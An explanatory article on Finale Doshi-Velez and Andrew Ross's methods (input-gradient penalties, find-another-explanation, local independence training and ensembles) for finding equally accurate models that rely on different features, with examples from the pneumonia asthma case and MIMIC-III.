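# Finale Doshi-Velez and Andrew Ross on models that are equally accurate for different reasons

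## Why equal accuracy can hide different reasons, and the first method for finding them (2017)

A machine-learning model learns from examples. Each example pairs a set of input features with a correct label, and a training procedure searches for a rule that leads from one to the other. Often the examples do not settle which rule that is. Several models may predict the labels equally well while relying on different features, and the usual accuracy score cannot tell them apart until conditions change and some of them start to fail. Between 2017 and 2020 a group at Harvard University built methods that train such models on purpose, as a set, so that a person can choose among them or a program can combine their predictions. (Several models trained for one task, with their predictions combined, form an ensemble.)

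Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer science professor at Harvard who works on healthcare and on making models that people can understand, leads the group. Andrew Ross, then a graduate student there, was first author of the main papers. Michael Hughes co-wrote the earliest one. Weiwei Pan, also at Harvard, and Leo Anthony Celi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined later.

### The pneumonia model

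The group's standing example comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which simply adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

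A less accurate system that produced readable rules exposed the problem. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely stay at home would have turned away the people whom intensive care had been saving.

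The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to repair that fault, but they could not know what else the networks had learned, so they used logistic regression, where anyone can read the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on 14,199 of the patients, with 46 features each. Five methods scored between 0.843 and 0.857, and the best model had learned the asthma pattern again. They suspected a similar explanation for two more of its terms, which made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective.

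Asthma is a shortcut in this dataset, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. Many shortcuts stay harmless until there is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. This can happen when a hospital begins to see older patients. The pneumonia case is worse because the relation itself changes once the hospital uses a model's score, instead of a doctor's caution, to decide who gets intensive care.

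### Underspecification

In 2020, three years after the Harvard group's first method, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues gave the wider problem its common name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave differently elsewhere. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) recounts that statisticians had known a closely related idea since 2001, when Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film of conflicting testimonies.

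One of the 2020 experiments used the health records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers trained 15 models with nearly identical pipelines. On ordinary held-out records, the models' area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model catches rare cases without raising false alarms, ranged only from 34.59% to 36.61%. But when the researchers altered the parts of the test records that reflect hospital routine, such as the time of day and the choice of laboratory tests, the number of decisions that flipped varied from model to model. So some models relied more than others on hospital routine and less on the patient's physical condition. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report the same pattern for images. Fifty networks that differed only in their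 random seed (the arbitrary number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples) were almost equally accurate on standard photographs, but their accuracy on some sets of corrupted photographs varied by orders of magnitude more.

The 2020 paper cites the Harvard group's work from 2017 but puts the pneumonia model in a different category, where the training data conflict with the model's purpose and using the asthma rule makes the model more accurate. The journal version, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), distinguishes this kind of structural mismatch from underspecification, where a good rule and a bad one are equally accurate. The distinction matters for all of the Harvard group's later work, because a search among accurate models can help only if at least one of them doesn't use the shortcut. Such a model exists for pneumonia if asthma adds little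 accuracy once the other 45 features are included. If asthma adds a lot, this kind of search won't find one.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) start from the input gradient, the vector of rates at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes. If slightly increasing one feature of an example changes the predicted probability a lot, the gradient has a large entry for that feature, and the model is responding to it near that example. The gradient is perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes.

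Other ways of explaining a prediction existed, notably LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Ross and colleagues found that gradients mostly agreed with LIME and were much faster to compute. For a small image of a handwritten digit, LIME took 1.54 seconds and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Speed matters because their method must compute an explanation for every training example on every pass through the data. Gradients are also differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust them directly.

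The push takes the form of an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$
L(\theta, X, y, A) = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2
$$

Here $n$ runs over examples, $d$ over features and $k$ over classes; $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The sum without a $\lambda$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the $\lambda_2$ term is a routine penalty that keeps the weights small. The middle term is new. It uses an annotation mask, $A$, which has a 1 wherever someone judges that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and a 0 everywhere else. Where the mask is 1, the loss grows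 with the square of the gradient, so training favours a model that ignores the marked features. A mask of all zeros leaves training unchanged, while a mask of all ones makes the model less sensitive to every feature, a technique that Drucker and Le Cun had tried in 1992.

Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients for irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant features should be. They also kept the features marked as irrelevant in the data, because a person's annotations may be imprecise and a soft penalty allows for some errors.

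The authors recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty on answers and the penalty on reasons are roughly the same size. Developers would normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but this favors models that use the shortcut if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In the authors' tests, values ten times too large or too small did little harm. At far larger values, the model ignores the labels and its predictions are no better than guesses.

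### Find-another-explanation

Filling in the mask by hand requires knowing which reasons are wrong. For when nobody knows, the same paper describes a procedure called find-another-explanation, which fills in the mask automatically.

1. Train a model with an empty mask, $A_0 = 0$.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example, and mark each component whose magnitude is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest. The authors often used $c = 0.67$, which marked 2 to 5% of the components.
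3. Train a new model from the start, with a penalty on the marked components.
4. Add the new model's largest components to the mask and repeat.

The search ends when accuracy falls or when the explanations stop changing. At that point, the authors wrote in 2017, "we have spanned the space of possible models". They also suggested that the number of models found roughly measures how redundant the dataset is, and that people could start by labeling or reviewing the examples on which the models disagree.

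Their cleanest test uses Toy Color, an artificial dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In every class 1 image, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A model can therefore classify perfectly using only the corners or only the top row. Ordinary training consistently produced the corner model, whatever the random starting point. On Toy Color, a test that varied only the seed, like the later Google experiments, would therefore reveal only the corner rule.

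Ross and colleagues could switch the model to the top-row rule by placing a mask over the corners by hand. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the dataset, though 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images. Find-another-explanation needed no annotation. Its second model used the top row. A third, penalised for using either rule, did no better than guessing, and its gradients were noise. Ross and colleagues had raised $\lambda_1$ a thousandfold to get this result, and they concede that the heavy penalty may explain the low accuracy. They rely instead on the fact that the explanations had stopped changing.

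Two further datasets contain a shortcut that is removed for testing. Iris-Cancer has only 100 examples, each combining four features of an iris with thirty features of a tumour, and both sets of features predict the same label. Over 350 random splits, a network averaged 92% test accuracy, but only 81% when the iris features were removed from the test set. A hand-made mask over those four features closed the gap almost completely. Without a mask, find-another-explanation first produced a model that relied heavily on the iris features and did badly without them. The later models had smaller gradients on those features, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy.

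Decoy MNIST does the same for handwritten digits. Each training image has a small grey square in one corner whose shade encodes the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. The network scored 98% in training and 96% in the test on plain digits, but 99.6% in training and 55% in the test with the squares. One iteration of find-another-explanation brought test accuracy back to the level of the plain digits, with no information about where the decoy was. By the final iteration, however, some models had begun to use the squares again, and too large a $\lambda_1$ made the results erratic.

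In both datasets, the model that failed later had the higher training accuracy, so choosing by training accuracy would have selected the model that relied on the shortcut. The models are not strictly "equally accurate", because giving up a shortcut lowers training accuracy, and the method depends on that drop being small. The researchers could tell which model had recovered because they had built the shortcut themselves and had test data without it, which a hospital usually does not have.

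The results were less clear on real text. The researchers trained a classifier on 5,000 word features to separate posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. The first model was 94% accurate. The words with the largest gradients changed from one iteration to the next and mostly stayed plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable, and there was no known second rule to check what the later models had learned against.

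Ross and colleagues relied on a domain expert to look through the set of models and decide which was right. With enough models that are right for different reasons, they wrote, "hopefully at least one is right for the right reasons". They acknowledged that judging a model's reasons is easy for a table of named medical measurements but hard for an image, where a gradient appears as scattered pixels. They also noted that gradients can shrink to zero far from the decision boundary, so an expert may see nothing for the examples where the model is most confident.

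### Where the search stops

Find-another-explanation works on these datasets because the first model relies mainly on a few features, leaving others for the next model to use. If the first model already responds to every feature, none are left. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a master's thesis that Doshi-Velez supervised, Ross softens the earlier claim to "we may have spanned" the possible models and works through a case where the search clearly missed some.

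Suppose each point has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone separates the classes perfectly, so one model could use only $x_1$, with a vertical boundary, and another only $x_2$, with a horizontal boundary. A network trained in the ordinary way tends to learn a diagonal boundary instead and respond strongly to both features everywhere. The mask is then all ones after a single round, so the next model is penalized equally for relying on either feature.

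That penalty cannot break the tie. The output of a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ changes by $2(w_1 + w_2)$ between the points $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. Among all weights that produce a given change, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so a penalty on the squared gradient again favors the diagonal solution.

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) describe the general failure in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*. If ordinary training returns a model that is sensitive to all features, find-another-explanation ends after one iteration, even when that model is a blend of several simpler ones. Marking features can't distinguish two models that use all the same features but respond to them in different directions. The group based its next method, local independence, on those directions.

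## Local independence and maximal sets of models (2018)

When two rules each classify a training set perfectly, ordinary training can return either rule or a mixture of both. In a 2018 paper for a workshop on human interpretability, Ross and colleagues argue that it tends to return the mixture, whatever type of model the developer chooses. They call the result a dense combination because the model responds to many features even though a few would be enough. Their method aims to recover the separate rules.

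They give two reasons for wanting this. A combination of rules is probably harder to understand than any one of its parts, however complicated the parts are. And an expert who can see the parts can choose the one most likely to stay accurate on new data. The method is meant to avoid returning a model that could have been broken down into simpler ones, though the models it returns aren't guaranteed to be simple.

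### Why training mixes rules

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a mathematical reason for the mixing in the simplest case, logistic regression on data that a flat boundary can separate. As gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, the boundary slowly approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

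Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are both at least 1 in one class and both at most −1 in the other. The nearest possible points are a distance of 1 from the vertical boundary $x=0$ and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, from the diagonal boundary $x+y=0$, so gradient descent converges toward the diagonal. The proof covers linear models and some restricted cases of deep networks, so it is only suggestive for the networks in the 2018 paper.

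Training does not always blend the two rules. On the Toy Color images from 2017, models learned the corner rule every time. Ross suspected in the master's thesis that the top-row rule was inherently harder to learn. In each of the 2018 paper's two-dimensional datasets, the two rules are copies of each other rotated by 45 or 90 degrees, so neither is easier. Training may well blend two rules unless one is clearly easier to learn.

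*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), a study of which features networks learn, cites the 2018 paper as showing that ordinary training tends to find simpler, more interpretable classifiers. The 2018 paper reports the reverse. Its abstract does mention recovering simpler classifiers, but as a result of the new method.

### Independence, completeness and the maximal set

The definitions apply to binary classifiers. A model $f$ takes an input from a space $\Omega$ and returns the probability of class 1. It counts as accurate if it correctly classifies more than a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the training data, for some small $\epsilon$ fixed in advance.

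Two models are globally independent if, for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole of $\Omega$, the output of one carries no information about the output of the other:

$$
p(f_i(x), f_j(x)) = p(f_i(x))\,p(f_j(x)).
$$

Accurate models must agree almost everywhere on the training data, so they can be independent in this sense only if the training data leave much of $\Omega$ empty. The definition also depends on the boundary of $\Omega$. For example, the functions $x+y$ and $x-y$ are dependent on a square where both features run from 0 to 1, because when $x+y$ is close to 2, both features are close to 1 and $x-y$ must be close to 0. The same functions are independent on a square turned by 45 degrees.

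Ross and colleagues wanted a definition that compares the rules themselves, so they made it local. Take an input $x$ and add a tiny random disturbance $\delta$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Write $r$ for the first model's output at the disturbed input and $s$ for the second's. The models count as locally independent at $x$ if, as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero,

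$$
p(r, s) = p(r)\,p(s).
$$

They are locally independent without qualification if this holds at every point of $\Omega$.

A set of accurate models is complete if no other accurate model is locally independent of all its members. A maximal set is the largest set that is both locally independent and complete. It contains only a few of the good models, each sensitive to changes in the input in a different direction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole collection of good models for decision trees and for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

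### From the definition to a penalty

Training needs a quantity that it can compute and reduce. Close to $x$, a smooth model is almost linear:

$$
f_i(x+\delta) \approx f_i(x) + \delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla f_i(x).
$$

The only random part is $\delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla f_i(x)$, the disturbance measured along the model's input gradient. For two models, these random parts are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert$ and $\sigma\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations cancels $\sigma$ and leaves the correlation:

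$$
\mathrm{Corr} = \frac{\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j}{\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert} = \cos(\nabla f_i, \nabla f_j).
$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For two jointly Gaussian quantities it depends only on the correlation:

$$
I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1-\cos^2(\nabla f_i,\nabla f_j)\right).
$$

This is zero exactly when the cosine is zero, meaning the gradients are at right angles. To first order, the probabilistic condition is therefore equivalent to this geometric one.

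Local independence training puts the squared cosine into the loss. It trains all $M$ models together to make this average over the training examples as small as possible:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\sum_{a<b}\cos^2(\nabla f_a,\nabla f_b)\right].
$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers, with one term per model. The second covers every pair of models and penalizes gradients that line up at the training points. Because the cosine is squared, opposite gradients are penalized as much as identical ones. When the gradients are nearly perpendicular, the squared cosine is about twice the mutual information, but it never exceeds 1, whereas the mutual information becomes infinite when the gradients are parallel. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradients, so shrinking them barely lowers the total penalty, whereas the 2017 penalty was aimed entirely at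 shrinking them.

In practice, Ross and colleagues use the gradient of the log-odds instead of the gradient of the probability, because probabilities very close to 0 or 1 cause numerical problems. The two gradients point in the same direction. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that both sums start at a similar size, and they use $\lambda=0.1$ throughout.

The developer must also choose $M$. In $D$ dimensions, at most $D$ non-zero gradients can be mutually perpendicular at a point, which sets an upper limit on $M$. Ross and colleagues found that, for a reasonable range of settings, when they set $M$ too high, some models became inaccurate while the gradients stayed different. A developer could therefore add models until accuracy drops.

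### Two rules worked through

Suppose the training points fill the two quadrants where $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, up to the axes. The rules "$x>0$" and "$y>0$" both fit these points. Their gradients point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the squared cosine between them is 0. The diagonal rule "$x+y>0$" also fits, but its gradient points along $(1,1)$, so its squared cosine with "$x>0$" is 0.5. The mutual information of that pair is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.5$, or about 0.35 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

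No other pair of linear rules reaches zero. A rule "$ax+by>0$" fits every point only if neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. If $a$ were negative, the rule would misclassify a point with a large positive $x$ and a tiny positive $y$. Two fitting rules with weights $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ have perpendicular gradients only when $ac+bd=0$. Neither product can be negative, so both must be zero, which means one rule uses only $x$ and the other only $y$.

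The example also shows why the models have to be trained together. If the diagonal model is trained first, any model locally independent of it must have a gradient perpendicular to $(1,1)$ everywhere, so its output is constant along lines parallel to $(1,1)$. Every such line passes through both classes, so the second model cannot separate them. The diagonal model alone is therefore a complete set, and a search that keeps it cannot add a second model, but it is not a maximal set, because a larger one exists. Ross had tried an early form of joint training on this problem in the thesis, and the two models ended up with perpendicular boundaries.

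The maximal set is no longer unique when the data have a gap around the axes. If each feature's absolute value lies between 1 and 10, the pair of boundaries can turn together by any angle whose tangent is below 1/10, or about 5.7 degrees either way, without misclassifying any point. The two boundaries stay perpendicular as they turn, so there are infinitely many maximal sets. Even without a gap, the tolerance $\epsilon$ allows a slight turn. An expert who receives one such pair cannot assume that it contains the rules that generated the labels, though in this example every alternative is close to them.

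Two rules can have perpendicular gradients even if they use the same features. The functions $2xy$ and $x^2-y^2$ both use $x$ and $y$, and their gradients are $(2y,2x)$ and $(2x,-2y)$. The dot product is $4xy-4xy=0$ at every point. Neither feature selection nor find-another-explanation can separate these rules.

### Experiments with known rules

Ross and colleagues tested the method on data whose rules they knew in advance. They built three two-dimensional datasets on a square running from −10 to 10, each based on a pair of functions. The first pair was $x$ and $y$, the second was the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, and the third was $2xy$ and $x^2-y^2$. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units only on points where both functions in a pair had the same sign, then compared the networks with each function over the whole square.

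The test separates the rules well because, on the full square, "$x>0$" and "$y>0$" agree on only half the points, while the diagonal rule agrees with each on three-quarters. Ordinary training produced a dense combination on all three datasets. Local independence training recovered the two original functions fairly well, including the curved pair.

The next dataset had eight features, each ranging from −20 to 20, and four labelling rules, each using its own pair of features. The training data came from the region where all four rules agreed. Ross and colleagues also tried four standard methods that are not neural networks. The table gives these methods' accuracy in training and on test data labelled by one rule at a time.

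| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rule 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rule 3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rule 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Neither logistic regression nor decision trees isolated a rule, although both have a reputation for being interpretable. Ross and colleagues describe what all four methods learned as dense combinations of almost all the rules. That description is a little generous to logistic regression, which scored 0.49 on the fourth rule, about what guessing would give. No method scored above 0.77 on any single rule despite near-perfect training accuracy, so the problem did not show up in training accuracy. An ordinary neural network also mixed the rules, but with local independence training, four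 networks each matched a different rule very closely.

These conditions were favourable because every rule was perfectly accurate in training and the experimenters knew how many rules there were. In the eight-feature dataset, the rules also used separate features, so their gradients were necessarily perpendicular.

### Raw images and learned representations

Images are harder, because the penalty can fall to almost nothing without the models becoming usefully different. Ross and colleagues found one such failure with convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on MNIST handwritten digits. Some pixels near the edge have the same value in every image, so a model can give one of them an enormous weight without losing accuracy.

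Suppose two models have identical gradients of length 1 on the pixels that matter. If each gradient also has a component of 10 on a different dead pixel, the cosine between the full gradients drops from 1 to 1/101, and the squared cosine to about 0.0001. The penalty falls almost to zero, even though the two models classify every real image the same way.

One model can also use every other pixel while a second uses the rest. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so both models use nearly the same information. In the extreme case where two pixels $p$ and $q$ are always equal, the rules "$p>0.5$" and "$q>0.5$" have perpendicular gradients but always give the same answer on realistic images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the same point with data that lie along a line, where two perpendicular models make identical decisions.

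In both failures, the gradients differ only in directions that real images never take. Realistic images occupy the data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that changing a gradient in directions that point off the manifold doesn't affect predictions on natural data. Later groups added penalties to keep gradients on the manifold. Ross and colleagues proposed first compressing the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers, its latent representation, and rebuild the image from them. The developer trains the autoencoder, freezes it, and then applies local independence training to classifiers that take the latent representation as input.

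They tried this on dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes generated from five factors: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. In the labelled training images, scale and both positions were either all above their medians or all below, so any of the three could predict the label. In the 10,000 test images, the factors varied freely. The autoencoder separated the two positions from each other but mixed both with scale, and scale with shape.

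An ordinary classifier used several factors, and on tests that depended on only one, it did better than guessing but not well. Local independence training produced two models that followed horizontal and vertical position almost perfectly. A third model did clearly better on scale than the ordinary classifier, but it didn't isolate scale as well as the other two isolated position, and it lost some training accuracy. Ross and colleagues took this loss as a sign that the method gives up accuracy gradually when it can't achieve both accuracy and independence.

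The set-up gave the method an important advantage because the autoencoder was trained on the full dataset, where scale and position vary independently. Only the labelled images had the misleading correlation. To use the method in the same way, a hospital would need unlabelled records without the bias of its labelled ones.

The trouble with scale is part of a wider weakness, which is that the penalty depends on how the inputs are recorded. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) gives an example in which two hidden factors are independent within each class but the inputs mix them. In a simplified version with one dimension per factor, the factors are $a$ and $b$, but the dataset records $u=a-b$ and $v=b$. The rule "$a>0$" then becomes "$u+v>0$", and "$b>0$" becomes "$v>0$". The squared cosine between the two rules' gradients is 0.5, so the penalty discourages the pair of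 rules it was meant to find. In the full example, which has more dimensions, the penalised loss can be lower for a classifier that reuses part of the first factor than for one that uses the second.

Ross and colleagues expect the method to work despite mixing if the representation distorts the true factors only by a conformal map, which preserves angles. The method handled the functions $x^2-y^2$ and $2xy$, which come from $x$ and $y$ by such a map. But changing the units of one variable can break this condition. The rules "$x+y>0$" and "$x-y>0$" are perpendicular when $x$ is in years. If the dataset records $x$ in months, their squared cosine rises to about 0.97, although both rules classify every case as before.

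### Noise, the number of rules and human readers

Ross and colleagues mention separate experiments in which the method was fairly robust to noise, but they give no results. They did not test rules that predict the label only part of the time, and they left the case of an unknown number of rules to future work. Real datasets usually have both problems. If accuracy drops after adding a fourth model, for example, there could be only three rules, or the fourth could be weaker than the others.

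They also did not run a study with people, although the argument for separating rules depends on human understanding. The group's closest later test is in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), where participants adjusted a model's latent numbers, such as by moving sliders, to turn one example into another. On dSprites and a set of artificial curves, their performance reliably distinguished models whose latent numbers matched the true factors from models that mixed them. This supports the idea that people cope better with separated factors. But these models generated examples instead of classifying them, and participants did not have to decide which of several accurate classifiers to trust.

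## Locally independent ensembles on benchmarks and intensive-care data (AAAI 2020)

The 2018 method separated rules so that a person could inspect them and choose one. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020) kept the training penalty but averaged the models' predictions, and asked whether the ensemble stays accurate under covariate shift.

Averaging models helps only if they make different mistakes, a property researchers call diversity. Suppose three models each misclassify 10% of cases. A majority vote is always right if no two of them err on the same case, but it is wrong 10% of the time if all three err on the same cases. Nobody can measure diversity on data that don't exist yet, so most training methods that promote it instead increase how much the models' predictions differ on the training examples. Ross and colleagues argue that this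 reduces accuracy and does little to control what the models do where there are no data.

### Diversity measured on training predictions

Their main contrast is negative correlation learning (NCL), a method from the 1990s. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) traces it to a way of splitting up an ensemble's squared error. Apart from noise in the target, the expected error of the average of $M$ models is

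$$
\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\text{covariance},
$$

where each term is an average over the models or pairs of models. Adding models shrinks the variance term but not the covariance term, which measures how far the models' predictions move together. NCL tries to reduce it.

*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) gives the training rule for a numerical target $y$. If model $m$ predicts $f_m$ and the ensemble's average is $F$, each training step moves the prediction against the quantity

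$$
(f_m - y) - \lambda\,(f_m - F).
$$

The first part pulls the prediction toward the target, and the second pushes it away from the average. With $\lambda=0$ the models train separately. With $\lambda=1$ the two copies of $f_m$ cancel and leave $F-y$, so only the error of the average matters. Training would then not change two models that predict 0.6 and 1.4 for a target of 1, although each is off by 0.4.

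In classification the conflict is harder to avoid. If the training labels are right, every accurate model must give the same answer on every training example, so rewarding disagreement there works against accuracy. The reward can also favor the wrong kind of difference. In the two-feature data from 2018, $x$ and $y$ always have the same sign in training. The rules "$x>0$" and "$y>0$" agree on the class of every training point but disagree throughout the two empty quadrants. Two versions of the diagonal rule, one more confident than the other, give different probabilities in training but never disagree about a class anywhere. NCL can score the second pair as more diverse than the first.

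*Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) proves that this kind of diversity also has a limit, because the average correlation between pairs of $N$ models cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$. The minimum is −1 for two models, −0.25 for five and −0.1 for eleven.

NCL has not done well in a recent test at larger scale either. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried several versions of it on language models and found no significant difference on out-of-distribution data between them and ensembles whose members differed only by chance.

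Rewarding different predictions can work, however, if the reward applies in the right place. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2020), from the same conference, presents a method that encourages models to disagree across all possible inputs instead of only at the training points. On regression tasks that included 38 datasets on how proteins bind to DNA, the method improved predictions on out-of-distribution examples without making them worse on familiar ones. This supports half of the Harvard group's criticism, that NCL's problem is largely where it encourages the models to differ.

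### A geometric definition of independence

The 2018 definition of local independence began with random noise around an input. The 2020 paper reaches the same penalty from a single small step. Start at an input $x$ and find the point $x_g$, within a small distance $\varepsilon$, where model $g$ has its highest output. Model $f$ is locally independent of $g$ if $f(x_g)=f(x)$ wherever one starts. In other words, $f$ does not change along the direction in which $g$ rises fastest. The measure IndepErr records how badly two models violate this condition:

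$$
\mathrm{IndepErr}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x_g)-f(x)\big)^2\right].
$$

Finding $x_g$ for every example during training would be slow, but for a small $\varepsilon$ it lies almost exactly along the input gradient of $g$, so $x_g \approx x + \varepsilon\,\nabla g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $f$ as linear over the step, then gives

$$
f(x_g)-f(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert\cos(\nabla f,\nabla g).
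$$

Squaring and averaging turns IndepErr into $\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\cos^2(\nabla f,\nabla g)]$. For example, if $g=x$ and $f=x+y$, a step of 0.1 along $x$ raises $f$ by 0.1, so the squared change is 0.01. The formula gives the same number, since $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ is 2 and the squared cosine is 0.5.

This form has two drawbacks as a training penalty. A model could lower it just by flattening its output, and swapping $f$ and $g$ can change its value. Dropping $\varepsilon^2$ and the gradient's length removes both problems and leaves the squared cosine, the penalty local independence training (LIT) already used.

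LIT therefore constrains only how predictions begin to change near the training points, not the predictions at those points. Its weakness is that the penalty covers only very small changes in the input. Because networks are nonlinear, two models whose predictions change differently near a training point could behave alike again further away, at the distances a real shift would cover. The definition can also restrict the input changes to the data manifold, which addresses the 2018 failure on raw images. The group demonstrated this version in two dimensions.

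### Training near the average and testing far from it

Ross and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets. The tasks were to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, classify radar returns from the ionosphere, distinguish sonar echoes of rocks from those of metal cylinders, detect abnormal hearts from scans (SPECTF), and predict whether the price of electricity would rise or fall.

They compared LIT with several ways of building an ensemble. Random restarts train the same network repeatedly from different starting weights. Bagging gives each model a different random sample of the training data. AdaBoost trains models in sequence, with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. NCL directly rewards different predictions, as does amended cross-entropy, a related method designed for classification.

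The researchers split each dataset in two ways. The first split was random, so the training and test data were alike. The second, the extrapolation split, used the half of the points nearest the origin for training and the farther half for validation and testing. The researchers had rescaled every feature to have a mean of zero, so the origin represented an average example. The models therefore trained on typical cases and were tested on unusual ones, while the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same.

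On the random splits, LIT was competitive with the other methods. On the extrapolation split, its largest gain was on the ionosphere data, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the best rival. That dataset has only 351 examples, half of which were available for training. On mushrooms, LIT reached 0.96 against 0.94. On sonar, SPECTF and electricity, the best methods were nearly tied.

The researchers also made the results look better by choosing the strength of the penalty using validation data from the farther half, the same region as the test data. A hospital that doesn't know how its patients will change has no such data. All the methods had this help, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it helps methods with an adjustable diversity penalty, such as LIT and NCL, more than random restarts, which have no such penalty.

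Moving away from the origin is also only one kind of shift, and not always the kind LIT was designed for. In the two-feature example, "$x>0$", "$y>0$" and the diagonal rule all still correctly classify points farther out in the same two quadrants. The rules disagree only when $x$ and $y$ have different signs. An extrapolation split can show the value of separate rules if features that agree near the average disagree in unusual cases, which may be true of only some of the five datasets.

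Across the experiments, ensembles with a lower squared cosine between gradients also tended to make less correlated errors on held-out data, which is some evidence that the local differences persist beyond the first small step. The result is also useful because computing the cosine requires no labels.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The hospital study used MIMIC-III, a public database that Celi had helped to build from intensive-care records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models predicted which patients would die. With 1,000 training cases, LIT reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.697 for NCL and 0.684 for random restarts. With the full training data, LIT lost this advantage, scoring 0.750 to NCL's 0.753. Validation also selected the weakest LIT penalty tested, so the models trained with almost no pressure to differ.

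A likely reason is that having far more cases rules out most of the poor models. With 1,000 cases, many models fit about equally well, and spreading the ensemble over them protects against settling on a poor one. If so, LIT is most useful when data are scarce or incomplete, which also fits the benchmark results.

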